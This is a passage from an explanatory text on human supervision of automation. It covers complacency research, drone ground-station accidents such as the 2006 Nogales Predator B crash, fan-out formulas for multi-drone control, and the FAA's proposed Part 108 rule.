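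Parasuraman's experiment shows why this is hard to achieve through experience alone. People whose computer always caught 56 per cent of the faults saw it fail seven times in every block, and still supervised it poorly. Experimenters are still studying how an aid's errors affect trust. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026), for example, used a simulated drone collision-avoidance task to examine how an imperfect aid's tendency towards one kind of error affected people's trust in it and dependence on it.

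### Which part of the job the machine does

Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels mainly described who chooses an action and who carries it out. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens extended the scale in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, which divides a task into four stages that a designer can automate to different degrees. The table illustrates the stages with the example of a second aircraft on a possible collision course.

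| Stage | What the machine can do | With another aircraft nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Collect, sort or highlight data | Show the other aircraft on a display |
| Analysing information | Combine data and predict | Calculate that the two paths will cross in 40 seconds |
| Deciding | Recommend or choose an action | Recommend a climb |
| Acting | Carry the action out | Climb on autopilot |

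Two systems with the same overall amount of automation can leave the pilot with very different work. One might predict a conflict with another aircraft and leave the response entirely to the crew, while another might show the crew little and then fly the avoiding climb itself. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens advised designers to judge each arrangement first by its effect on the operator's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill, and then by the machine's reliability and the harm a wrong action could do. They favoured extensive automation of the first two stages, gathering and analysing information, where it was reliable, and more caution about automating high-risk decisions.

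An experiment with 30 people had already suggested that the stages have different effects. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and David Kaber reported that a machine that carried out people's decisions helped them while everything was working, but they recovered better from failures if they had kept some part in carrying out the actions.

Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis, *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. They ranked each experiment's conditions by degree of automation, which rises when the machine does more within a stage or takes over a later stage. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved clearly and workload fell, though less consistently. Situation awareness got worse, and so did performance after the automation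 failed. These declines were most likely to appear once the machine moved from analysing information to choosing actions.

One plausible reason is that people who receive an analysis still have to weigh the options, which keeps them aware of the situation, while people who receive a decision can approve it without weighing anything. Onnasch and her colleagues concluded that designers can't allocate tasks in a way that fully serves both routine performance and recovery from failures. For a device that rarely fails, or fails harmlessly, a designer might reasonably choose routine performance.

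The meta-analysis combined the experiments mainly by whether their differences were statistically significant, so it shows the direction of the effects more reliably than their size. It also had only eighteen experiments from which to locate a boundary between stages, and most of them used simplified tasks. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning disputed whether the pattern extends to real work, reporting that they had not found it among licensed nuclear plant operators in realistic control-room simulators. These operators work in trained crews with procedures for failures, unlike the students in most laboratory studies. The trade-off may therefore apply more to an untrained driver than to a professional crew.

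### Whose fault is complacency?

NASA's reporting system for aviation incidents defined complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance, based on an unjustified assumption that all is well. By that definition, the cause is the operator's attitude. Parasuraman's group quoted the definition in 1992 but measured how many failures people missed. People can also miss failures for other reasons, such as being busy with something more urgent.

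Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made this objection in 2000, in *Attention and Complacency*. They argued that nobody can call an operator complacent without first working out how often a sensible operator would check a display. Looking at one display takes time from the others, so even an ideal operator will sometimes miss something.

In the gauge experiment, a fault that the computer missed stayed on the screen for ten seconds, so a person had to look at the gauges at least every ten seconds, or 60 times in a block, to be sure of catching every one. Someone who looked every 30 seconds would catch about a third. With the more reliable computer, 60 looks would catch two faults, which the program would have corrected anyway after the ten seconds. The experimenters had also told people to focus on the joystick and the fuel, and looking at the gauges less often seems a reasonable response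 to those instructions.

But that can't be the whole explanation. People with the less reliable computer had seven faults to catch in each block instead of two, so if they were weighing effort against reward, they should have looked more often. Yet they did no better than people with the more reliable one. People whose computer varied in reliability caught more faults without getting significantly worse at the joystick or fuel tasks, so the extra attention apparently did little harm to their other work. Both comparisons rest on small groups, but they suggest that people with a computer of constant reliability were checking it less than they could have.

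Alberdi (2009) argued that terms such as "over-reliance" can misrepresent why people fail to act when an aid is silent, and so lead organisations to the wrong remedy. Organisations tend to choose training or new procedures, which address only some of the causes. Alberdi drew partly on a study of computer support in health care, which suggests that the problem is not limited to pilots. The accountability experiment supports Alberdi's argument, since making pilots answerable for their performance did not significantly improve it. Researchers can still use "complacency" to mean too little checking, without implying that the operator is lazy, provided that they measure the checking.

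### Handing the task back now and then

Adaptive automation moves tasks between person and machine during the work, instead of fixing the division in advance. It might take over a task when the person is overloaded and return it when things are quiet. A program can switch tasks on a schedule, according to a model of the person's workload, or in response to the person's performance. Supporters of adaptive automation hoped it would lower workload without the loss of skill and involvement that permanent automation brings.

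In their 1992 report, Parasuraman and his colleagues also tested how people perform when they take a task back from a computer. Another 24 young adults did the joystick, gauge and fuel tasks by hand for ten minutes, let the computer do one of them for ten minutes, and then took it back. They repeated this cycle four times. Automating one task improved joystick tracking significantly and shortened responses to the gauges, but the benefit mostly disappeared with practice. Taking a task back caused no lasting loss of performance. Parasuraman and his colleagues called these results preliminary, because each automated period lasted only ten minutes and the effects might differ after several hours.

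In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested whether a spell of manual work makes people better supervisors. People supervised an automated engine display over three half-hour sessions while doing two other tasks by hand. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine task for ten minutes. In another group, only people who had been monitoring poorly took over. Before this, all the groups had detected few of the automation's failures. Afterwards, both groups detected significantly more than people whose engine task had stayed automated. The result agrees with Kessel and Wickens's finding that manual experience helps people monitor, and with Bainbridge's advice on regular manual practice.

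*The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, a 1996 thesis by Kaber, tested 30 people who worked with automation for 0, 20, 40, 60 or 100 per cent of the time, at five levels of automation. The share of time affected their workload and a second task, but had little effect on situation awareness or performance on the main task, which depended more on the level of automation. The pilots in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) responded faster on a monitoring task when a control task was partly rather than fully automated. This suggests that designers can also keep pilots involved by giving them a permanent share of the control.

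Changing the division of work during a flight can cause problems that mostly don't appear in simple laboratory tasks. Each switch changes what the pilot must do, and some of the surprises that Curry recorded on the 767 began when the autopilot changed mode without a command. A program that returns control because the pilot seems underworked would need to make the switch obvious and avoid making it just as the pilot becomes busy.

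## Drone ground stations and their accidents, 1994 to 2010

The Predator, a slow, propeller-driven drone with a 49-foot wingspan, first flew in June 1994, two months after the Nagoya crash. It could stay in the air for more than 24 hours, and by 2009 the US Air Force kept dozens of Predators and their larger successors over Iraq and Afghanistan. Airline pilots had trouble following their automation even from inside the aircraft, and Predator pilots had to do it from a ground control station, where everything they knew about the flight came through screens and a loudspeaker.

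### Flying a Predator

Williams reviewed the main US military drones for the FAA in *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (2004) and found that only the Predator's controls were at all like a cockpit's. Its pilot had a joystick and rudder pedals and saw ahead through a camera in the aircraft. A sensor operator in the next seat worked the mission cameras. A head-up display laid flight data over the camera picture, and a lower screen showed the menus and warnings.

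Two crews shared each flight in Afghanistan. According to Route Fifty's *Control systems cited in unmanned aerial vehicle crashes* (2009), a crew at Kandahar took off using a local radio link, then handed control to pilots at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, who flew the mission by satellite and handed the aircraft back for landing. The Air Force kept the landing crew near the runway because the satellite delay forces pilots to make gentle corrections, which are too slow for lining up to land in a crosswind.

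The pilot on the ground also lost most of the outside view, along with motion, sound and an immediate response from the aircraft. The pilot depended completely on a camera that covered 30 degrees. During a landing in November 2006, a fault changed the camera view on a border-patrol drone, and the pilot steered the drone off the side of the runway.

The autopilot made taking over harder still. Anthony Tvaryanas, an Air Force major whose work Williams summarises, found that the head-up display did not show whether the autopilot was on. The joystick had no effect while the autopilot was on. An airline pilot can disconnect the autopilot with one button, but a Predator pilot had to go through four menus, which took about seven seconds on average. A Predator cruising at 70 knots covers more than 800 feet in that time.

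### Counting the accidents

Jason McCarley and Christopher Wickens wrote that military drones had mishaps several times as often as crewed aircraft, and in some cases more than thirty times as often. In *Human Factors of UAVs*, they used this record to argue for carefully designed rules for civilian drones.

Such comparisons are somewhat unfair to the drones, because mishap rates generally fall as an aircraft type builds up flight hours. Jaussi and Hoffmann (2018), in *Manned Versus Unmanned Aircraft Accidents*, examined one that compared the Predator's rate of 14.2 aircraft per 100,000 flight hours with 1.6 for the A-10 attack jet. Before the period compared, the A-10 had flown 3.8 million hours and the Predator about 17,000.

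Williams wanted to know how often human factors played a part, and treated each aircraft separately because their controls had so little in common.

| Aircraft | Service | How it landed | Accidents | Involving human factors | Commonest human factors problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter | Army | Pilot standing by the runway | 32 | 15 (47%) | Landing errors (7 of 15) |
| Shadow | Army | Automatic system | 24 | 5 (21%) | None stood out |
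| Pioneer | Navy and Marine Corps | Pilot outside, watching the aircraft | 239 | 68 (28%) | Landing errors (46 of 68) |
| Predator | Air Force | Pilot in the ground station, by camera | 12 | 8 (67%) | Procedural errors (6 of 8) |
| Global Hawk | Air Force | Automatic, programmed before the flight | 3 | 1 | A faulty mission plan |

The Hunter and Pioneer needed an external pilot, who stood outside and steered with a controller like those used for model aircraft. Moving the stick right sent the aircraft to the pilot's right as it flew away, but to the pilot's left as it came back to land, so the pilot had to reverse a habit at the most difficult moment of the flight.

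The shares in the table are not strictly comparable. Williams could get only summaries of the Air Force's most serious accidents, while the Navy's list covered 239 mishaps at several levels of damage. Many entries were a single sentence long, and Williams sorted them partly by personal judgement. An accident could also count twice. For example, if an engine failed and the display didn't make this clear to the crew, the accident counted as both a mechanical failure and a human factors problem.

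These choices matter because published figures for the Predator differ widely. In an Air Force study reported by FlightGlobal, Robert Nullmeyer, Robert Herz and Robert Leonik blamed human factors for 12 of the 15 Predator crashes costing over $1 million in 2004 to 2006. They blamed mechanical causes for 12 of 15 in 1997 to 2003, a period that largely overlaps the one in which Williams found human factors in two-thirds of accidents. Double counting probably explains part of the gap. The later shift towards human causes doesn't show that pilots got worse. The overall mishap rate was falling, and if engineers prevent engine failures while crews err as often as before, the crews' share goes up.

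Tvaryanas was more interested in the causes of the errors. He found that reports on 89 per cent of Predator accidents discussed the design of the displays and controls, but only 44 per cent of those reports named it as a cause. He and his colleagues then studied 221 US military drone mishaps in a 2006 paper. In *Recurrent error pathways in HFACS data*, Tvaryanas and Thompson (2008) searched 95 Predator mishaps and safety incidents for repeated sequences, to test the theory that accidents follow recurring patterns, in which case a near miss can give warning of a later crash.

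### Rated pilots and automatic landing

The Army and the Air Force disagreed about who should fly drones and how much of the flying to automate. The Air Force required a fully qualified pilot, a commissioned officer trained on ordinary aircraft, to handle Predators throughout each flight (The Register, 2009). The Army trained enlisted soldiers as operators and kept its control stations inside the war zone. Its Shadow took off from a launcher and normally landed automatically. The operator could not see the aircraft and relied on an observer to report that it had landed.

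The dispute became public in April 2009, when John Young, the Pentagon's outgoing weapons buyer, complained that the Air Force had ignored his instruction to fit every Predator with automatic landing, according to Malenic's *Air Force Defends Against Criticism On Drone Losses*. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Young attributed 36 per cent of Predator accidents to human error, many of them due to problems with the ground station, and expected automatic landing and better stations to cut losses by 25 per cent.

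The Air Force said it would add automatic landing eventually. Air & Space Forces Magazine defended the Air Force, pointing out that no system was available for the Predator because the Global Hawk's weighed too much. The Army's version of the Predator, the Sky Warrior, was not ready for combat. Shephard Media's *AAI's One System Ground Control Station Automatically Launches and Lands Sky Warrior* reported that it had landed automatically three times in one set of test flights. Air & Space Forces Magazine also argued that the Air Force had already reduced accidents a good deal by moving its landing crews into the war zone.

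Neither side had the figures it needed. A Pentagon spokesman admitted that there were no Army data to compare with Young's. Williams's counts help a little, because the Army flew both drones landed by external pilots and drones landed automatically. External pilots' errors in takeoff and landing accounted for 10 of 32 Hunter accidents, or 31 per cent. Failures of the automatic landing system accounted for 6 of 24 Shadow accidents, or 25 per cent. These shares show that the Army had exchanged one kind of landing accident for another, but without the number of landings they can't show which method was safer.

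Automatic landing also may not have helped the Predator much. Of the eight Predator accidents that Williams linked to human factors, six involved procedures and only one involved a landing error. Eight accidents up to 2003 are thin evidence about the much larger fleet of 2009, but they suggest that the ground station deserved at least as much attention as the landing.

More automation also moved some mistakes to people far from the flight. Global Hawk planners programmed everything from takeoff to landing beforehand, and needed three to five weeks to write and check a plan. On one flight the aircraft diverted to another airfield because of a temperature problem. When the crew ordered it to taxi, it accelerated, failed to make a turn and left the runway, which collapsed the nose gear. A bug in the planning software had put a taxi speed of 155 knots into the plan, and the crew did not know.

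### Nogales, 25 April 2006

The best-documented drone accident of the period involved a Predator B owned by a civilian agency, US Customs and Border Protection. The manufacturer, General Atomics, flew the 10,000-pound aircraft, a relative of the Predator, under contract from an Army airfield in Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board described the evidence in its *Brief of Accident* (2007) and the design problems in its *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to Customs and Border Protection.

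The ground station had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot flew from one, and a Border Patrol agent worked the camera from the other. If the pilot's console failed, the pilot could take control from the second one. Each console had a condition lever, whose function depended on the console's role:

| Lever position | Console flying the aircraft | Console working the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Fuel valve open, engine runs | Iris opens |
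| Middle | Fuel valve closed, engine stops | Iris locks |
| Back | Propeller feathers | Iris closes |

Camera operators usually left the lever in the middle, which was sensible until someone transferred control of the aircraft to that console.

The consoles repeatedly locked up, freezing their screens. The station's computer log recorded nine lock-ups in three months, including two just before this flight. A technician got the system working by swapping the main processor cards between the consoles, and the aircraft took off nearly two hours late. At 3 a.m. a new pilot took over for the second time that night. About half an hour later, the lower screen on his console went blank, then came back with frozen data, and he decided to move to the camera console.

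The checklist for this switch required a pilot in each seat and listed five settings. The pilot recalled checking that the stability system was on and the ignition was hot, which are the first two items. The third was to match the fuel and propeller lever to the position on the other console. He told investigators that he was in a hurry, and he had not opened the checklist. The technician, who should have acted as copilot, did not do so. Recorded data show what followed:

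- 03:32:57: control moved to the second console, with its lever in the middle position, and the fuel valve closed.
- 03:33:01: an engine-out warning appeared on the lower display.
- 03:33:15: the camera picture disappeared.
- 03:35:03: the station lost all data from the aircraft.

The correct warning was on the screen within four seconds, but it appeared among several others in no order of importance. The second console's upper display did not normally show engine data, because camera operators had no use for them. A tone also sounded, but the station used the same tone for every fault, and the technician thought it meant they had lost the satellite link. The pilot could see that the aircraft was losing height but didn't know why. He concluded that the second console had also locked up.

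The technician cut the radio link so that the aircraft would start its lost-link plan, which began with a climb. This would have been reasonable if both consoles had frozen, but the second was working normally. The Board concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had recognised the problem quickly. Cutting the link removed the main way to restart it, and the aircraft couldn't climb without an engine.

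With the engine stopped, the aircraft ran on its battery and switched off its satellite link to save power. The automatic ignition system needed that link, so it could not restart the engine. The aircraft also switched off its transponder, the radio that reports its identity and height to air traffic control, and controllers lost track of it as it sank out of its reserved airspace. It soon dropped below the line of sight of the ground antenna, and at about 3:50 it hit a hillside within 100 yards of a house. Nobody was hurt.

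The pilot had 3,571 flight hours, including 519 on the original Predator, but only 27 on the Predator B. The older model had no condition lever to match. He had not completed the training on handovers. A trainee official at the agency had verbally approved him to fly on condition that an instructor was in the station. When the screens froze, the instructor was in another building, and the pilot called him on a cell phone.

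The Board gave the missed checklist and the absent instructor as the probable cause. It listed the unresolved lock-ups, the manufacturer's maintenance and the agency's weak oversight as factors, but did not mention the lever as a cause or a factor. Yet its first recommendation to the agency was to have the manufacturer change the system so that a crew could not shut down the engine by accident. This focus on design seems the better diagnosis, because a console that blocks control until the levers match does not rely on the pilot remembering a checklist every time, including at half past three in the morning with a frozen screen. General Atomics proposed a change of this kind after the crash.

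In *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*, Carrigan, Long and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued that the Board's report had missed many of the underlying errors. The letter to the agency, which made 17 recommendations on matters from spare parts to a backup pilot, addresses some of this criticism. The Board's *Brief of Aviation Accident* (2007) lists five more recommendations for the FAA.

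### Familiar faults

The lever combined two problems that cockpit researchers had known about for years: controls that look alike and controls whose effect depends on the mode. Chapanis's shaped knobs dealt with the first, but would not have helped with a lever that had two functions, as the descent knob at Strasbourg did. The Predator B's designers also introduced a hazard that the Airbus lacked, because the lever's function changed when the pilot took control, without anyone touching it.

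On a Hunter drone, a member of the ground crew switched off the autopilot. The pilot had no display of its status and did not notice, much as the Eastern crew had not noticed over the Everglades. Predator pilots complained that the key sequence for the lights was almost the same as the one for cutting the engine. During one flight, a Predator pilot accidentally started a program that erased the aircraft's working memory.

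Williams's explanation was that most of the companies designing these stations were not primarily aircraft manufacturers and had not based their displays on established aviation practice. He also thought that operators of most drones mainly issued commands and checked that the aircraft had accepted them, rather than flying it directly, so copying a cockpit would not have solved the problem. The Air Force had been warned in 1996, when its Scientific Advisory Board called the link between people and system the greatest deficiency in drone designs, as Williams (2006) pointed out in *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents*.

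Drone makers did not always learn from their own incidents either. In July 2004 a Coast Guard crew testing an Altair, a close relative of the Predator B from the same manufacturer, switched consoles with a fuel control out of position, and the engine stopped. The aircraft was high enough for the crew to restart the engine. Williams described the incident in his report that December, 16 months before the Nogales crash.

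### Handovers and lost links

Airline crews had no real equivalent of the handover that went wrong in both cases. Airline pilots share one set of throttles, so the engine settings stay the same when one takes over from the other. Each drone console has its own levers, which can be set differently from the other's, and the aircraft responds to whichever console is in control. In another accident, a Predator crew did the handover steps in the wrong order, which turned off the engine and the stability system, and the aircraft dived into the ground.

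During a handover, a ground station can send one aircraft a command meant for another. After a Shadow was damaged on landing, its crew sent a command to stop the engine, but the aircraft's broken antenna did not receive it, and the software kept the command waiting. When the crew took control of a second Shadow on its approach, the station sent it the waiting command, and it crashed. No display had made clear that the command was still pending, and the crew had not completed the checklist.

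Drone pilots could also lose the link to their aircraft, a problem airline pilots don't have. Before the Nogales flight took off, another pilot had set the first altitude in the lost-link plan to 9,000 feet. The aircraft later moved to an area where it was cleared to fly between 14,000 and 16,000 feet, but nobody changed the setting. Even with a working engine, it could have flown below its reserved airspace, at a height that made it harder to regain contact. If the crew never regained contact, the aircraft would have flown until it ran out of fuel, because this Predator B could not land by itself.

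In August 2023, an MQ-9, the military Predator B, touched down normally but lost its link to the ground station three seconds later, according to the U.S. Air Force investigation. This time the station gave a loud beep and a red warning naming the lost link, but the landing crew could no longer command the aircraft. The accident cost $21.5 million.

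## One operator and many drones, from 2001

Each Predator over Afghanistan needed a pilot, a sensor operator and a second crew near the runway for takeoff and landing. Military planners wanted one person to supervise several aircraft instead, and the Pentagon called for such systems in its roadmap for 2005 to 2030. The study *Predicting operator capacity for supervisory control of multiple UAVs* links this aim to a push for more automation and fewer staff.

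One person can supervise several drones only if each flies safely by itself for a while between commands. Starting in 2001, computer scientists at Brigham Young University in Utah worked on ways to measure that interval, using ground robots instead of aircraft.

### How many can one person supervise?

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long a person can ignore the robot before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to restore its performance. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood defined fan-out as the number of robots one person can operate at once, and related it to measures like these.

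Suppose a drone can fly for 60 seconds without attention and then needs 10 seconds of the operator's time. Its full cycle lasts 70 seconds. The operator is free for 60 of them, which is enough to attend to six more drones for 10 seconds each. The total is seven:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1 = 60 / 10 + 1 = 7

This assumes that the drones are all alike and work independently, that no two need help at the same moment, and that the operator always notices at once when one does. It also assumes that the operator never rests, since seven drones fill all 70 seconds. Earlier studies had found that operators who were busy more than about 70 per cent of the time performed significantly worse. In this example, five drones would already take up 50 of every 70 seconds, or 71 per cent.

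### Adding the time that drones spend waiting

Mary Cummings, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and her colleague Paul Mitchell thought the formula left out something important. A person can solve only one difficult problem at a time, so drones that need help often have to wait for it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, counted the time a drone waits while the operator works on its problem as part of interaction time, and added the other waiting separately:

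fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each drone in the example waits 20 seconds per cycle, fan-out falls from seven to 60 / (10 + 20) + 1 = 3, even though the drones are as capable as before. To get back to seven, the drones would have to fly unattended for three minutes instead of one.

The extra waiting occurs when a drone queues while the operator deals with another one, or when the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. The formula treats these alike, which seems to penalize queueing too heavily, because it already counts the operator's work on the other drone as that drone's interaction time. It doesn't count the time lost to unnoticed problems anywhere else. Cummings and Mitchell offered the formula as a cautious upper limit, not as a prediction of how many drones a person could control.

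They then measured the waiting in a simulator. Twelve people, nine of them with some piloting experience, each supervised four simulated drones sent to attack air defences. The drones flew their own routes, and the operator changed the plans when targets or threats changed. Each person worked through two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 unexpected changes and one with 13. Three people used each of four versions of the schedule display:

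- a table of times
- a graphical timeline
- the timeline with warnings of busy periods and advice on how to avoid them
- the timeline with a computer that armed and fired the weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds

| Why the drone waited | Average time |
|---|---|
| The operator was working out and sending a solution | 81.5 seconds |
| The operator was busy with another drone | 35.0 seconds |
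| The operator had not noticed the problem | 263.7 seconds |

Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 per cent of all waiting in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one. When Cummings and Mitchell put the harder session's waiting times into the formula, predicted capacity fell by 36 per cent with the most automated display and by up to 67 per cent with the others.

Operators did badly in the harder session when they used the display that gave advice. They became so absorbed in fixing the busy periods it predicted that they neglected drones that needed help immediately. This resembles Onnasch and her colleagues' finding that performance tends to suffer once a machine moves from analysing information to choosing actions. But operators did better with the display that chose and acted by itself, so the problem may have been this particular advice, which often solved one conflict by creating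 another.

The experiment supports the general point about waiting more strongly than it supports any ranking of the displays. Only three people used each display, and differences in unnoticed problems across the four displays were not statistically significant overall. Cummings and Mitchell inferred that an operator had missed a problem when a drone needed help and the operator was doing nothing, so they may have counted some silent thinking as inattention. The simulation also ran several times faster than real time, which gave operators less time to notice problems than they would have on a real mission.

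Earlier simulation studies had reported that one person could control from 1 to 12 aircraft, depending on how automated the aircraft were. Researchers are still revising the formula for estimating this number. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) propose a model that they report is more accurate than the usual models based on neglect time.

### Four hours with little to do

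In the formula, a longer neglect time is always better, because each drone needs the operator less often. But an operator whose drones rarely need help may stop paying attention, which lengthens the waiting time. Researchers disagree about how much the job itself causes this. Wohleber (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, contrasts two explanations of the vigilance decrement, the decline in attention during long monitoring. Hancock blames dull laboratory displays that give people no sense of control, and real control rooms need not use such displays. Warm and his colleagues argue that monitoring makes a decline more likely however good the display is.

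In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues (2013) had each participant supervise several simulated vehicles for four hours. The vehicles planned their own work with a scheduling program that sometimes made mistakes, and the system needed the person's input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes.

Participants were distracted for almost half the time on average. They became less able to stay focused on the task over the four hours, but they generally reacted faster to the system's prompts, perhaps because they had learned what to expect. The best performer paid full or divided attention for most of the session. The runner-up scored only 1 per cent lower despite being distracted for almost a third of it. He returned to the task at regular intervals, just often enough to help the automation when necessary. Four of the top five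 were distracted for more than a third of the time.

The experiment doesn't support MIT News's report that operators performed better "with a little distraction". Nobody assigned some people to be distracted and others not, so people who were good at the task may have been able to do well despite more distraction. The average participant was also distracted more than a third of the time, so the top performers may have been less distracted than most. The safer conclusion is that people can do well on a very quiet task without constant attention if they return to it often enough.

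Designers could try to regain operators' attention with alerts. *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control* (Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, 2012) describes a follow-up study in which each participant supervised the vehicles for four hours with alerts and four hours without them. The alerts seemed to help people who were distracted for much of the time, but might not suit people who could concentrate for long periods. A control room that used the same alerts for everybody could therefore interrupt its most attentive operators for no benefit.

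### Calling a play

In 1967, Ferrell and Sheridan reduced waiting by having operators send goals instead of movements. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman developed this idea for teams of vehicles in a 2007 paper on what they called delegation interfaces. They modeled these interfaces on a sports team's playbook. A coach can call a play without telling each player where to step, because the players know the play and adapt it to what the other team does.

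A drone operator might call a play named "search this area". The computer would divide the area among the drones, plan their routes and fly them. The operator could also add details, such as which drone goes first or which valley to avoid, and the computer would work out the rest within those limits. In terms of fan-out, a play shortens interaction time, because one command directs several drones, and lengthens neglect time, because each command covers more work. The operator also decides how much to delegate each time, whereas a level on Sheridan and Verplank's scale usually describes a choice the designer made in advance.

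Parasuraman, Miller and three colleagues tested a simple delegation interface in 2005. People supervised up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag against an equal number of opponents. They could call plays, direct robots to points on the map one at a time, or do both. With the delegation interface, they won more often and finished sooner when they could not predict whether the opponent would attack or defend. They performed best when they could mix plays with direct control, though they reported a slightly higher workload. In a further experiment, flexible interfaces had an advantage with four robots but not with eight.

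That last result is the most useful for anyone hoping to increase fan-out. Choosing how much to delegate takes time, and people controlling eight robots may have had none to spare. Winning a short game is also weak evidence of how well someone would notice a play going wrong after three quiet hours. An operator who has called a play needs to know which details the computer filled in, much the same problem that airline pilots had with modes.

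### Six drones and one operator

The FAA paid for a test with real aircraft. *Final Report for Piloting Multiple, Simultaneous UAS BVLOS* (Ljungren, 2023) describes work by the consultancy Anzen Unmanned on small security drones made by Asylon. BVLOS stands for "beyond visual line of sight", meaning the operator can't see the aircraft.

The team listed every task an operator had to do, how often it had to recur and how long it took, including the time to switch from the previous task. The operator could do only one task at a time. For a regular scan of the displays, the number of drones multiplied by the time per scan must not exceed the longest safe gap between scans. This is close to the reasoning behind fan-out, but with a safety deadline instead of neglect time. The analysis gave a maximum of six drones for this equipment and mission.

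In May 2023, seven operators supervised up to six simulated drones through more than 50 runs that included lost links, low batteries and approaching aircraft. Ljungren reports no potential safety issues. In flight tests that June, one of the seven and a man who had been a supervisor in the simulator runs took turns operating the drones from a control room in Pennsylvania. Two or three of the drones in each test were real, and the rest were simulated. The crews made 87 flights, 47 of them with real aircraft.

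After each test the crew members rated their workload on a standard NASA questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. Their median score was 23, compared with medians of about 48 for piloting aircraft and 52 for air traffic control in a review of other studies. But the 23 includes scores from the supervisors and the safety pilots at the drones' launch sites as well as the two people operating six drones. The highest score, 87, came from a test in which an operator had six drones and unplanned aircraft approached at three locations at once.

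The drones avoided much of the danger by descending automatically when another aircraft broadcast its position nearby. Two aircraft that approached the airport were not broadcasting, and the safety pilots on site saw them and warned the operator. So the flight tests showed that one operator could manage six drones with people standing beside the real ones, but not that the operator could have managed alone at a busy airport, a riskier setting than the team had designed for. Nobody tried seven or eight drones, so the tests can't confirm that six is the limit.

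### The proposed Part 108

For this test, American rules required the team to get one waiver to fly drones out of sight and another to let one person fly several at once. The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2025), a set of proposed regulations known as Part 108, would replace case-by-case permission with standing rules for deliveries, farming, surveying and other low-altitude work.

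The FAA proposed two jobs for companies that need a full operating certificate because of the size of their fleet or the size, weight or speed of their drones. An operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety, and a flight coordinator would oversee the flights. According to Pilot Institute, a training company, one coordinator could monitor several drones at once through a deliberately simple interface. The FAA explained that "the role of the pilot has and will continue to decrease" as drones become more autonomous (quoted in DroneXL, 2025).

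Coordinators would give high-level commands, not fly by hand. Industry groups objected that this would rule out traditional control by a pilot, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). The drone company DroneUp opposed dropping the remote pilot role and called for more comprehensive training for coordinators.

The case for removing manual control is fairly strong when one person supervises many drones, because an operator who hand-flies one over a delayed link neglects the others. The demand for training is more convincing than the demand for manual control, because a coordinator who can only choose between commands such as "return" and "land" still has to recognise that something is wrong and know which command will make it worse. The crew at Nogales failed to do this.

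The best-known numbers in the proposal are easy to misread as staffing ratios. DRONELIFE reports that a company with a simple permit could fly up to 100 delivery drones at the same time, or 25 for uses such as farming and surveying. These limits apply to the company, however many people it employs. If five coordinators shared 100 drones, each would have 20. With 30 seconds of interaction and waiting per drone, as in the earlier example, every drone would have to fly for nine and a half minutes between interventions:

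neglect time = (20 − 1) × 30 = 570 seconds

A delivery company could check this against its logs by counting how often staff step in and how long each problem waits. Without those figures, a ratio of staff to drones shows how the company has arranged its work but doesn't measure how well its staff can supervise. Ljungren also cites a 2023 FAA survey by Williams of companies that use drones as air carriers. It concluded that crew needs differ between operations because the level of automation, the number and type of aircraft, and the length and pace of the work vary so much.

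The FAA is behind schedule on the rule, having missed a September 2024 deadline before publishing the proposal on 7 August 2025. It took comments until October and reopened the discussion in January 2026, mainly on devices that let aircraft detect each other electronically. According to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*, more than half of the original comments concerned a plan to make some crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position give way to drones. The safety pilots in Ljungren's test had to spot aircraft of this kind.

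By late 2026 the FAA had not issued the final rule. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that it had been under White House review since 10 July and that the FAA's legal deadline was 7 December. Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, had told a drone industry meeting that the published proposal was "very much what's coming", according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*. His remark suggests that the final rule will keep the flight coordinator, but the details could still change.

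### Wingmen without pilots

Air forces want fighter pilots to direct drones, often called uncrewed wingmen, that fly alongside them. In 2025 Boeing announced that one operator aboard an Australian E-7A radar aircraft had directed two of its MQ-28 jet drones in flight and a simulated third. Later that year General Atomics announced that the pilot of an American F-22 fighter had directed one of its MQ-20 drones from a tablet in the cockpit.

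These demonstrations show that the radio links and commands worked. To measure how supervising drones affects pilots, an air force would have to compare what pilots miss and how well they fly with and without the drones.

A fighter pilot has less time for drones than an operator at a desk. In the first example above, where no drone has to wait, each one takes 10 seconds of attention in every 70. A pilot who could spare 30 per cent of their time, or 21 seconds in every 70, could supervise two such drones. In combat, flying the fighter could take all of the pilot's attention, and the drones would then need to continue safely without new commands.

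## Airline accidents and smaller crews, from 2009

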